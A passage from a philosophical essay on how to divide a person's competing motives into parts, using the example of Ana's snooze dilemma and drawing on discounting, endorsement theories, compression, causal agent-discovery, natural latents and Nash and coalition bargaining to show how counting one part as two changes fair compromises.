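Values in between give every length of time in between, so the ranges form a continuum. Suppose sleeping on is worth 9 on a mild morning and 11 on a freezing one. A modeler who draws the line at four hours would assign Ana's wish for sleep to one interest on the mild morning and to another on the freezing one. One who draws it at a day would assign the wish to the same interest on both mornings. The curve gives no reason to prefer either line.

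The boundaries might still be real if Ana's actual rewards fell into clusters, with some prevailing for minutes, others for months, and almost none for periods in between. Most modelers would then put the line in the same gap. Whether her rewards cluster this way is an empirical question that the shape of the discount curve doesn't answer. The ranges also depend on which discounting model we use to calculate them.

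Ainslie can keep the mild and the freezing mornings together because he also groups motives by the kind of reward they serve. But then the kind of reward determines the boundary, and we would have to decide whether warmth, rest and not thinking about the exam are one kind of reward or three.

A part's time range may change. A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes someone with a hangover who wants to be productive and regrets the party. The long-term motive has an incentive to weaken the short-term one, which doesn't care enough about the future to resist, so in theory the long-term motive should win. The commenter suspects that people keep partying partly because they make it part of their identity, which turns a motive for one evening into a motive for years. If Ana starts to think of herself as a night owl, her wish to sleep in could also become a long-term motive.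 A modeler would then have to decide whether the old part's time range has lengthened or a new part has appeared.

Time ranges also leave out the conflict Plato started from. In *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, on Brains Blog, the philosopher Nora Heinzelmann imagines a diner who orders dessert while telling her friends that she would prefer a good night's sleep. On the standard discounting model, what she prefers, values and chooses at any one moment must agree, so either she isn't ordering wholeheartedly or she isn't sincere. The same would follow for a muttering Ana, since only one interest can prevail at six.

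### Which desires does Ana stand behind?

Perhaps Ana should decide where the boundaries go. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from most animals in having desires about their own desires. Someone addicted to a drug may want to take it and also want that craving not to move him. Frankfurt says that such a person identifies with his desire to abstain, and that the craving moves him like an outside force. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea suggests a boundary. If the desires people want to be moved by are their own, and the desires they want not to be moved by are alien, the boundary runs around the desires they endorse.

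At ten in the evening, Ana wants her wish to study to determine what she does in the morning, and she would happily be rid of her wish to lie in. The endorsement test therefore clearly puts studying inside the boundary and sleeping in outside it. But it doesn't settle whether the wish to lie in is a part with its own preferences or only a disturbance, which was one of the main differences between the descriptions of Ana.

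The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire. If Ana's wish to sleep doesn't automatically represent her, it's unclear why her wish to be rid of that wish should, rather than being one more desire in the conflict. Ana may well have a desire one level higher, since she sometimes wishes she weren't so hard on herself about sleep, but that desire would need backing too. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. This is true to experience, but Ana could commit herself decisively to one desire at ten and a different one at six.

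Watson proposed separating what people value from what merely moves them. Ana's own standpoint would then consist of what she judges worthwhile when she is calm and reflective. This avoids appealing to higher and higher desires, but it favors her judgments at those times and excludes those of the self in charge at six.

Kulveit thinks that the way we question people could matter as much as the time of day. In an exchange with Armstrong, he compared a person to a corporation. An AI that wants to serve a corporation could watch what it does, ask it through an official channel, or study its employees and try to account for their values. It could also ask about *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences should count. Kulveit argued that even this wouldn't give a single answer for a human. Depending on the questions, the same person could come to side with explicit reasoning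 and the conscious mind, or with heart and soul, love and joy, and all the parts that don't put things into words. In either case, the person's meta-preferences would support the view of themselves they had reached.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana gives some weight to explicit reasoning and the rest to her feelings, including when she decides how much weight reasoning deserves. Her reasoning recommends a weight of 0.9 for itself, while her feelings recommend giving it only 0.2. If she follows whichever side currently has more weight, she moves to 0.9 and stays there if she starts above 0.5, and moves to 0.2 and stays there if she starts below it. She would sincerely endorse either result, and an interviewer may influence which one she reaches. Opening with questions about consistency may push her toward 0.9, while asking when she last felt happy may push her toward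 0.2.

Armstrong agreed that there are almost certainly multiple outcomes of this kind. He said that this was why he wanted to preserve all of a person's meta-preferences, at least to some degree. One way to do so is to average the two recommendations, using Ana's current weights:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,r + 0.2\,(1 - r).$$

If she starts at 0.9, this gives 0.83, then about 0.78, and eventually two-thirds. She also ends up at two-thirds if she starts at 0.2, so the interviewer's opening questions no longer matter.

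Averaging would make Ana accept a compromise that her own meta-preferences reject. If she has settled at 0.9, she thinks reasoning should count for more than two-thirds, and if she has settled at 0.2, she thinks it should count for much less. The authority for the compromise therefore comes from the helper's rule, not from her endorsement. The helper also needs to know whose recommendations to average, and here we assumed that Ana consists of reasoning and feeling.

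### Which criteria need the parts first?

Applied to three kinds of morning, the criteria often disagree about whether Ana has a boundary between sleep and study at all:

| What happens at six | Conflict | Breakdown of reasons | Time range | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks she should get up, but snoozes | Yes | Yes, but only around the principle she ignores | Yes | Yes, with the wish for sleep outside |
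| Ana now thinks that sleeping on is better | No | No | Yes | Depends on when and how we ask her |
| Her thumb moves before she can think | No | No | No | No |

Plato's argument in its basic form assumes the least. It requires only that two opposed attitudes exist at the same time, but it lets us group the remaining desires however we like. If we limit the argument to clashes between reason and appetite, it presupposes the parts. Dividing a person by time ranges doesn't presuppose parts, but it requires us to sort rewards into kinds and choose cutoffs. Davidson's criterion requires us to decide first which of Ana's changes are irrational. Pears's version of it also presupposes the parts, because they cause the breakdown that is supposed to define them.

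Of the three criteria, endorsement depends most on a division we already have. If we ask Ana which desires she stands behind, the answer may come from the Ana who reasons or the Ana who feels, at ten or at six. To use her answer, we must already know which of them speaks for her, which is what we needed the criterion to determine.

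## Can simplicity, separability or causal tests draw the boundaries?

People who disagree about Ana could run a formal test and compare their results without first deciding which Ana to ask. At least four proposals bear on her case. They involve finding the shortest description of her behavior, the places where she separates easily into parts, whatever in her responds when her actions start to have different effects, and the hidden variables that every good model of her must contain.

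### The shortest description

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) gives a test similar to Kulveit's test of short and efficient description, but more exact. His example is a picture made of 900 dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits, one to say whether each dot is black or white. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a much shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

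We can treat a record of Ana's mornings in the same way. If she either gets up or snoozes on each of 100 mornings, a plain list of what she did takes 100 bits. A theorist who gives her a new self every morning has to state what each self wants, which also takes 100 bits, so that division captures no pattern in her behavior.

Other divisions do better. Suppose one modeler describes Ana as a single agent who makes mistakes. This description takes 15 bits and gets 10 of the 100 mornings wrong. Another modeler gives her two parts, which takes 33 bits and gets 5 mornings wrong. Specifying which mornings are exceptions takes about 44 bits for the first description and 26 for the second, so both total about 59 bits. If the error rates stay the same, every further hundred mornings adds about 18 bits more to the one-agent description than to the two-part description, so the two-part description becomes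 shorter.

Dennett thinks that some ties never break. In his example, Brown and Jones both interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about the general shape of her beliefs and desires but not about every detail, so they sometimes bet on different actions, perhaps even on whether she will kill herself. Each wins some of these bets, each treats the losses as noise, and nothing about the wins and losses helps either of them to improve. In that case, he argues, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never really disagree. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones do disagree about what Ella will do. (This also means that their accounts aren't observationally equivalent, unlike many of the divisions of Ana.)

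A third observer could do better than both Brown and Jones by combining their interpretations. Suppose each gets 5 of 100 yes-or-no predictions wrong, and never the same ones. They then disagree 10 times, and each is right on 5 of those occasions. The third observer could trust them whenever they agree, and would need only 8 bits to record who was right the other 10 times, compared with 26 bits for either interpreter's list of errors. With enough data, this saving exceeds the number of bits needed to state the second interpretation. The shortest description would therefore use both, which supports Dennett's claim that neither is the correct one but also shows that an observer doesn't have to choose between them.

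The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. For general-purpose programming languages, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, and a gap that grows by 18 bits every hundred mornings eventually exceeds that length. But if two divisions make the same predictions, the gap between their description lengths doesn't grow with more data. We can still use compression to reject a division whose description is needlessly long in any sensible language, such as a division that gives Ana an accordion-loving part and further parts to cancel it out, but not to choose between divisions with descriptions of similar length.

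Which of Ana's two divisions for Saturdays is simpler can depend on the vocabulary used to describe them. In the first, the part that likes guitar best prefers sleeping in to seeing her parents, and in the second it prefers seeing her parents. Each division consists of two rankings of four activities, so the two descriptions are equally long in a plain language. The first is shorter in a language with a word for effort, and the second is shorter in a language with a word for sociability, because each word names the ordering that fits that division.

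*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do this. This criterion would count against an accordion-loving part found in Ana's brain with the kind of flexible map used to find an algorithm in untrained networks. But it wouldn't distinguish between the two Saturday divisions if equally short programs could read both off her brain.

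### Goals or reactions?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison of descriptions into a probability. An observer watches a system and considers two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule that connects what it senses to what it does. An *agent* has a goal and mostly takes the best available action toward it. If $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices, then an observer who starts out undecided should believe that the system is an agent with probability

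$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment applied this to a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons. The odds were about 900 to 1 that the triangle was an agent when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and hundreds of millions to one that it was a device when it ran in circles. A thermostat falls in between, because "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple.

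Ana's snoozing resembles the thermostat. On ordinary mornings, "press the button when the alarm rings" describes her behavior about as simply and accurately as "get as much sleep as possible." But if she also unplugs the clock when the button breaks and wears earplugs when her roommate gets up early, the first description needs a new clause each time, while the second stays the same. The test would then favor an agent that wants sleep over a device that follows a rule.

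The result can depend heavily on what kinds of agent the observer allows for. In one trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. Orseau and colleagues' figures imply that if agents had to keep one goal throughout, the odds were about a trillion to one in favor of the triangle being a device rather than an agent. If agents could occasionally switch goals, the odds were about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent.

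Ana also sets off toward one goal in the evening and turns toward another in the morning. A modeler who assumes that goals can't switch may conclude that she is a poor agent or a complicated device, while one who allows switching will find an agent. But the test can't distinguish one agent who changes her mind from two selves who take turns, because the same sequence of goals has the same probability under either description. Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system, so their test can check a proposed part but doesn't locate its boundaries.

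### Strong links inside, weak links between

We can look for boundaries where interactions are weak. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. According to a course summary of *The Architecture of Complexity*, links within a component of such a system are generally stronger than links between components. Simon suggests charting who talks to whom in a society. Families should appear as dense clusters in the chart, even if nobody has marked them in advance.

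We could draw a similar chart of Ana's motives. Two modelers disagreed earlier about whether her health belongs with her comfort or with her degree. Suppose we nudge one motive at a time and record how much of the change carries over to another:

| Pair of motives | Within the hour | Over a term |
|---|---|---|
| Health and comfort | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Health and degree | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Comfort and degree | 0.1 | 0.1 |

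If we look only at the first column, the separability test groups health with comfort and leaves the degree on its own, because Ana worries more about missing sleep the cozier she is. Over a term, however, caring more about her degree leads her to look after herself, so health belongs with the degree. The modeler has to decide which time span matters.

If the three motives don't affect one another and Ana adds up their pulls, every link between them is zero. We could then count three parts or group them however we liked, because the links within a group would be no stronger than the links between groups.

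The strength of a link can also change with circumstances. A blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), objects that non-linear effects make it hard to disentangle the influences of connected subsystems. For example, a little worry about an exam may leave Ana's wish for sleep unchanged, while a lot of worry keeps her awake and makes that wish much stronger the next morning. Someone who studied her in a quiet month would draw a boundary between the worry and the wish that doesn't hold in exam week.

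Even in one week and over one time span, people with different training may measure different kinds of link. The philosopher William Wimsatt observes in *Complexity and Organization* (2022, first published about ten years after Simon's essay) that different theoretical perspectives can cut the same system into parts whose boundaries don't coincide. In biology, *Parts as proxies* (2014) cautions that functional units in organisms don't always match discrete structures or behaviors, and that some functions may be spread across the whole body, as the fight-or-flight response seems to be. A neuroscientist might likewise group Ana's motives by the circuits they share, a doctor by the hormones that affect them, and a friend by the projects they serve. Each could find strong links within groups and weak links between them, and still disagree with the other two about what the groups are.

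Separability also doesn't show whether a part has preferences. Ana's heart and lungs have none, yet they are easier to tell apart than her ambition and her fear of disappointing her parents.

### What adapts when the button changes?

An experimenter can look for a system's wants by changing the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets prices for profit is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

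In one example, a mouse chooses to go left or right on ice, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the wrong side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If we move the cheese mostly to the left and let the mouse learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also adapt if we make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, we make its chance of getting the cheese independent of where it goes. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it wanted to be on the right only as a means to the cheese.

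Kenton and colleagues combine many such experiments into a map of which decisions serve which goals. Decisions that connect to the same goal, directly or through a chain of shared goals, belong to one agent, and unconnected groups of decisions belong to separate agents. Unlike the test for agents and devices, this procedure can show how many agents there are.

Take two of Ana's decisions, whether to set the alarm in the evening and whether to snooze in the morning. We change how much sleep the button gives her and how much she learns by getting up, and we give her time to get used to each change. The method might find any of these:

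| What Ana's decisions respond to | Result |
|---|---|
| The evening decision serves only studying, and the morning decision serves only sleep | Two agents |
| Both decisions serve both studying and sleep | One agent |
| The evening decision serves studying, but she goes on pressing the button when it no longer gives her sleep | One agent, and the snooze isn't a decision |

The first result fits two successive selves, and the third fits one agent who makes a mistake. So the experiments can distinguish descriptions that we couldn't tell apart from a record of ordinary mornings.

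But two selves who discount the future in Laibson's way would produce the second result. Both value studying and sleep, and differ only in how they weigh the two. The method would therefore merge them into one agent, even though the evening self would pay to overrule the morning self. Kenton and colleagues report a similar failure with a person and a robot assistant who share a goal. Their procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which they hope to correct in future work.

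We can separate Ana's selves again by adding two variables to the map, one for how good the outcome is by her evening standards and one for how good it is by her morning standards. Sleep and studying then become means to two different goals, and the method finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the modeler includes. They advise using only variables that we know how to measure and change. The added pair looks doubtful by that standard, because it's unclear how an experimenter could change Ana's evening standards and leave everything else about her the same.

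The number of agents the method finds also depends on how detailed the map is. In a common design for learning programs, a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an *actor* chooses the action with the best prediction. If the map includes the critic's predictions, the method finds two agents, because the critic's goal is accuracy and the actor's goal is to follow the predictions. If the map includes only the action and its results, the method finds one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both maps as accurate. The method therefore can't find deliberation and impulse behind a single press of the button by Ana unless the modeler includes something inside her as a variable.

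A modeler also has to decide how long to wait for a system to adapt. If a heater suddenly starts cooling the room, its thermostat won't change its behavior, so on this definition the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Ana's snoozing may be similar. If the snooze button stops giving her extra sleep, she might keep pressing it for a month before she stops. In that case, the habit alone isn't an agent, but the habit together with the learning that formed it is.

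The proof that the method finds the right map assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes however they like. Nobody could control a real person's life that way, so the method may be more useful for thinking about which experiments would distinguish two descriptions of Ana than for testing her.

### A part that every modeler has to find

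The divisions of Ana that cause the most trouble predict the same behavior with different hidden parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two people who make the same predictions can be sure that a hidden variable in one model corresponds to something in the other. Say that two modelers assign the same probabilities to what they can observe and agree on how to split it into at least two pieces. A hidden variable can then meet two conditions:

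- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, one piece tells us nothing more about another.
- **Redundancy.** Each piece on its own is enough to work out the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. For a gas at equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent. We can work out the temperature from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one chunk doesn't help us predict the details of another far away.

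If each modeler's hidden variable meets the mediation condition, the first modeler can be certain that the second modeler's variable, whatever it may be, determines hers exactly when hers is a natural latent. Her variable must be redundant because the second modeler could use the first observed piece itself as a hidden variable, since knowing a piece completely leaves nothing more to learn about it from the others. If the guarantee covers this choice, the first piece must determine her variable, and the same argument applies to every other piece. Therefore, if both modelers have natural latents for the same pieces, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

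We would want this from a privileged division, and we can find one in Ana's Saturdays. Suppose one part is in charge for a whole morning and makes two choices, one between guitar and studying and the other between sleeping in and visiting her parents. Under the first division, guitar always goes with sleeping in, and studying with visiting her parents. Either choice reveals which part is in charge, and nothing else connects the two choices, so the part in charge is a natural latent. The second division predicts the opposite pairing, so supporters of the two divisions would no longer agree about the observations.

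If a part draws a new lot for every choice, the choices are independent. A constant hidden variable then meets both conditions, and it is the only one that does, because natural latents can differ only in their labels. The theorem therefore supports no division in this case, where the two Saturday divisions were equivalent.

Real parts would be less predictable than this. Suppose that both parts are equally likely to be in charge and that each acts in character nine times out of ten. Our uncertainty about who is in charge is one bit before Ana does anything. It falls to an average of 0.47 bits after one choice, 0.14 after three and 0.005 after nine. The theorem allows for small errors, so a part comes close to being a natural latent if it stays in charge for eighteen choices (nine for each piece), but not if it takes over for a single press of the snooze button.

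Parts that act at the same time are harder to separate. If Ana adds up their pulls, her choices can show the margin by which sleep wins, but not the strength of each pull. The margin could be a natural latent, which any modeler would have to find, but the individual pulls couldn't be.

Mediation can also fail. If Ana feels guilty about snoozing and studies through lunch, her morning helps predict her afternoon even when we know which part was in charge of each. The modeler would have to add guilt to the hidden variable, and would then have to be able to infer how guilty she feels from either the morning or the afternoon.

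The result also depends on how we split the behavior we compare. If a lottery picks a part to be in charge for each whole Saturday, that part is nearly a natural latent when we compare the morning and afternoon of the same day, but not when we compare one Saturday with the next, because the two days are independent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two modelers can agree on a split, and they note that some distributions have no natural latent.

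They do see signs that minds usually converge on the same concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have candidate meanings in mind before they hear it. People also seem to understand each other when they mention "the part of me that wants to sleep." But they may share only the concept of wanting to sleep, without agreeing on what else belongs to the part.

### Do the tests agree?

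The tests agree in some easy cases. Suppose Ana has two parts, a musician who cares only about music and a student who cares only about her degree, and one of them runs her whole day on each of fifty Saturdays. Each day contains eighteen choices between the two pursuits, and changing one part leaves the other as it was. Recording every choice separately takes 900 bits, while recording which part was in charge each day takes 50, plus a few to describe the two parts. Links are strong within each part and weak between them, and either half of a Saturday is enough to tell which part is in charge. An experimenter who treats the two kinds of Saturday as separate variables will also find two agents with separate goals.

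Other cases split them:

| Test | Evening and morning selves with Laibson's weights | Three modules that set a value on sleep, set a value on studying, and compare the two |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | One agent or two, with the same formula | Three simple reactions |
| Separability | Probably one part, since a change in what she values affects both selves | Three parts |
| Adaptation | One agent, unless the map includes each self's standards | At most one agent |
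| Natural latents | No part, if every day goes the same way | At most the gap between the two values |

Agreement among the four tests is often weak evidence for a boundary, because they all depend on what a modeler chose to record and so can go wrong together. If nobody records Ana's wish to see her parents, no test will find a part that has it, and all four may agree on a division that leaves it out. There would be stronger evidence for a boundary if it survived when modelers with different interests chose the variables, time spans and vocabulary. The division between the musician and the student would survive many such changes, but a modeler who recorded only one decision, how Ana generally spends her Saturdays, would find one agent who cares about both music and her degree.

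When the tests disagree, each may still reveal something true about Ana. The modules are separable, and the one that values sleep doesn't adapt to anything. So if warmth alone determines how much that module values sleep, a helper can turn down the heating without overruling a part of Ana that wants to stay in bed. If Ana then gets up, fetches another blanket and goes back to sleep, there may be such a part after all.

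## What changes when one part is counted as two?

Suppose the tests show that one part of Ana wants to work and another wants to rest, but don't settle whether the wish to work is one wish or two, one for money and one for status. Someone who only wants to predict her behavior can use whichever description is more convenient. But the choice matters to someone who wants to treat her parts fairly, because many rules for finding a fair compromise depend on how many parts there are.

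### Ten free hours

Ana has ten free hours to divide between work and rest. Her work part and her rest part each care only about their own hours, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The standard rule for such problems is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains from agreeing. If Ana works for $x$ hours, the product is $x(10-x)$, which is largest when each part gets 5 hours.

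If a modeler counts money and status as separate parts, the product becomes $x^2(10-x)$, because every hour of work serves both. This is 125 at five hours of work, 144 at six and 147 at seven, and it peaks at 6⅔. The part that wants rest loses an hour and forty minutes, although only the modeler's description of the other side has changed. With $k$ parts served by work, the answer is $10k/(k+1)$ hours, so nine such parts would leave Ana one hour of rest.

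Giving each half only half as much at stake doesn't undo the effect of the split under Nash's rule. If money and status each value an hour of work at 0.5, the product is a quarter of its former size for every $x$, so the peak stays at 6⅔. Nash wanted the rule to ignore changes of scale because it isn't clear how to compare one party's units with another's. Halving the stakes does work under a rule that adds up pulls, as when Ana's ambition and her fear of disappointing her parents together pulled as hard as deliberation had alone.

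Nash derived the product from four requirements. The parties shouldn't waste anything, the scale used to measure each party's gains shouldn't matter, parties in identical positions should get the same, and removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the outcome. We can get Ana's 6⅔ hours from these requirements. If we measure the gains of money and status in units of 6⅔ hours and the gains of rest in units of 3⅓ hours, the three gains add up to 3 however Ana spends her time. If the parts could share 3 units in any way, they would be in identical positions, so each should get 1. Working for 6⅔ hours gives each of them 1, so by the last requirement it is still the answer when most other ways of sharing are unavailable.

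So anyone who accepts Nash's requirements and a list of three parts has to accept 6⅔ hours. To get back to 5, we can give the parts unequal weights, written as exponents. If money and status share the weight that the work part had, the product is

$$x^{1/2} \cdot x^{1/2} \cdot (10-x) = x(10-x),$$

and Ana works for 5 hours again.

### Votes and lotteries

Counting one part as two changes the outcome more under majority voting. If the parts vote on how many hours Ana should work, work and rest tie on every proposal. If work is split into money and status, the two win every vote for more work, and rest gets nothing. Giving money and status half a vote each restores the tie.

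Ana could also draw a part at random and let it decide how to spend all ten hours. With two equally likely parts, she works 5 hours on average. With three equally likely parts, she draws one that chooses work two times in three, and the average rises to 6⅔ hours. If the money and status parts instead share the original chance of one half, the average is still 5 hours.

A proof by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explains why the lottery gives the same numbers as the Nash product. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, they study bargaining between moral theories rather than people, and they prove that the two methods agree when there are two sides with opposite favorites, any mixture of the favorites is available, and each side gets its worst outcome if bargaining fails.

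But there may be no fact about what happens when bargaining fails, since neither moral theories nor Ana's parts literally bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including the worst outcome for each side, doing nothing, and the random draw. If the fallback is a draw with equal chances for money, status and rest, sharing the exponents isn't enough. The draw already gives work 6⅔ hours on average, and money and status would veto any change that helped rest, because it would hurt them. They would have to share their chances in the draw as well.

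### Losing by joining forces

Money and status have so far benefited from the same hours. Now suppose that paid shifts bring Ana only money, while unpaid work on a well-known project brings her only status. If the three parts bargain separately, each gets 3⅓ hours. If money and status send one delegate to bargain with rest, the delegate gets 5 hours, or 2½ for each of them, which is 50 minutes less than each would get by bargaining separately.

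The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining as a group than by bargaining alone. This is called the *joint-bargaining paradox* because people usually form groups, such as trade unions, to strengthen their position. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) reports an explanation by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues. People who merge into a group exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders. Splitting the work part in two had the opposite effect because it gave work a second right to talk.

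In Chae and Heidhues's *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, a group counts as one institutional player whose preferences come from those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give the formula. The parties choose the agreement that maximizes

$$\prod_i (x_i - d_i)^{1/c_i},$$

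where $x_i$ is what member $i$ gets, $d_i$ is what $i$ would get without an agreement, and $c_i$ is the number of members in $i$'s group. Money and status have exponents of ½ because they form a group of two, so this is the same division of weights that returned Ana to 5 hours. One requirement behind the formula is that a group of interchangeable members does as well as a single representative would. Cloning a part therefore gains it nothing as long as the clones stay in one group. Bergantiños and colleagues add that five other solutions, developed for a wider class of games, reduce to this one when applied to bargaining.

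The paradox arises in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything until everyone agrees. Each party already has a veto, so joining forces gives them no new threat. Chae and Heidhues show that it can help in other situations. Vidal-Puga discusses a three-person example in which the first two can get 1 each alone, the third can get about 2.69, and all three together can get about 5.19. If the first two can get 2.5 as a pair, bargaining as one raises their shares from about 1.22 to 1.25 each. If they can get only 2 as a pair, it lowers their shares from about 1.135 to 1.125 each.

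Vidal-Puga's remedy lets a group make proposals in proportion to its size, so that its members keep their rights to talk. When the pair can make only 2, an agreement with the third person adds 0.5 to what the two sides could get separately. The pair now takes two-thirds of that 0.5 instead of half, so each member gets about 1.167. In a later version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) reports that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one.

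If we weight groups by size in Ana's case, money and status together get 6⅔ hours whether or not they merge. But then work once again gains hours when a modeler splits it. As long as separate parties count equally, no rule can both protect money and status from losing hours when they merge and prevent work from gaining hours when it is split. With weighting by size, a modeler could also strengthen work by giving it idle members, because, as Vidal-Puga accepts, a player who contributes nothing may still add to the power of the group it joins.

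Many options lie between equal groups and groups weighted by size. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions from a few general requirements. In each solution, the bargaining power of a group with $c$ members is proportional to $c^\alpha$ for some constant $\alpha \geq 0$, which the requirements don't determine. If we use this power as the exponent for each side of Ana, money and status together get 5 hours when $\alpha$ is 0, about 5.9 when it is 0.5, 6⅔ when it is 1, and 8 when it is 2.

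Even if every group has equal power, we have to decide which parts belong together:

| Grouping | Paid shifts | Unpaid project | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate parts | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| Money and status against rest | 2½ | 2½ | 5 |
| Money against status and rest | 5 | 2½ | 2½ |

The second row is natural for someone who contrasts effort with ease, and the last row for someone who contrasts necessities with comforts. In the second row, the wish for status gets half as much time as the wish for rest, only because the modeler has grouped status with money. That seems fair if money and status are two names for one ambition, but rather unfair if they are as different from each other as either is from rest.

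### Counting moral theories

Philosophers have a similar problem when they ask what someone should do if she isn't sure which moral theory is right. According to one proposal, *My Favourite Theory*, she should follow the theory she finds most likely. Suppose she is 95 percent confident in prioritarianism, which says that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but she doesn't know how much more. She divides this confidence equally among 20 versions, so each gets 4.75 percent. The remaining 5 percent goes to utilitarianism, which counts equal benefits equally. If every version is a separate theory, her favorite is utilitarianism, even though she is 95 percent confident that it is false.

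The philosopher William MacAskill used an example like this to argue against a principle for counting theories that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested in 2014. Under this principle, two theories are versions of the same theory exactly when you are certain you will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. The versions of prioritarianism might disagree about some future choice, so the principle counts them as separate theories.

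Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives two replies. If the objection is that she should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on a rule that can lead her through a series of choices that leaves her worse off. If the objection is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. (He rejects My Favourite Theory anyway, because it can require a plan that is worse in expectation according to every theory the person takes seriously.)

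The second reply is a fair defense, but it doesn't determine which wishes count as one part. Gustafsson and Torpman's own principle does, though the result would be awkward for Ana. Her wishes for money and status would count as one part only if she were certain never to have to choose between them. If there were a small chance of her being offered an unpaid post with an impressive title, they would count as two. Under the unweighted Nash product, the part that wants rest would then lose an hour and forty minutes because of an offer that Ana may never get.

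Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by using the person's confidence in each theory as its exponent in the Nash product. Since $x^a x^b = x^{a+b}$, two identical copies of a theory have the same effect as one copy with their combined confidence. They call this property *clone independence*. They note that the usual Nash product has no such exponents.

This works well for moral theories because probability theory fixes the total. If someone is 95 percent confident that some version of prioritarianism is true, her confidence in the separate versions has to add up to 95 percent, however many she distinguishes. Ana's wish for work isn't something she assigns a probability to, so we would need something else to fix the total.

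### Splits that leave behavior alone

Weights also matter when we use a division to predict what a person does. Lee and colleagues combine parts by logarithmic pooling. In Lemma 13, they prove that splitting a part leaves the whole person's probabilities unchanged if the new parts' weights add up to the old part's weight and if pooling only the new parts, in proportion to those weights, gives back the old part.

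Suppose we describe Ana's parts by how they would divide their time between paid work, unpaid work and rest:

| Part | Paid work : unpaid work : rest |
|---|---|
| Work | 4 : 4 : 1 |
| Rest | 1 : 1 : 16 |
| Money | 16 : 1 : 1 |
| Status | 1 : 16 : 1 |

If work and rest have equal weights, Ana's ratio is 2:2:4, so she rests half the time. Money and status pool to the work part, so the second condition holds. If money and status each have a weight of ¼ and rest keeps its ½, the ratio is still 2:2:4. If all three have equal weights, the ratio becomes 1:1:1, and Ana should rest a third of the time.

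In this case, a modeler who gives the three parts equal weights will notice the mistake, because Ana rests more than the model predicts. Someone who recommends a fair compromise won't see a mismatch like this. If he tells Ana to work for 6⅔ hours and she does, that isn't evidence that he counted her parts correctly.

Even when the weights are divided correctly, a part can be better off in the pool than on its own while one of the parts inside it is worse off. Lee and colleagues prove this in Theorem 14. They start with a parent part that gains from joining the pool, split it, and lower one child's probability for a particular outcome until that child loses, while keeping the pool the same.

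One of Ana's earlier divisions shows how this can happen. She spent her time on work, rest and play in the ratio 4:2:1. One of her two equally weighted parts had the ratio 16:10:5 and gained from belonging to her. We can split that part into two equally weighted parts with the ratios 64:10:5 and 4:10:5. Pooling these gives 16:10:5 again, so Ana behaves as before. But the first new part would like to work 81 percent of the time, and the second would rather rest than work. By Lee and colleagues' measure, both lose from belonging to Ana, although the part they make up gains.

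This problem arises only if the new parts want different things, since exact copies would each gain or lose just as the original does. If a helper promises that no part of Ana will be worse off, the same action by the helper may therefore keep the promise under a coarse division and break it under a finer one.

### More parts or more options?

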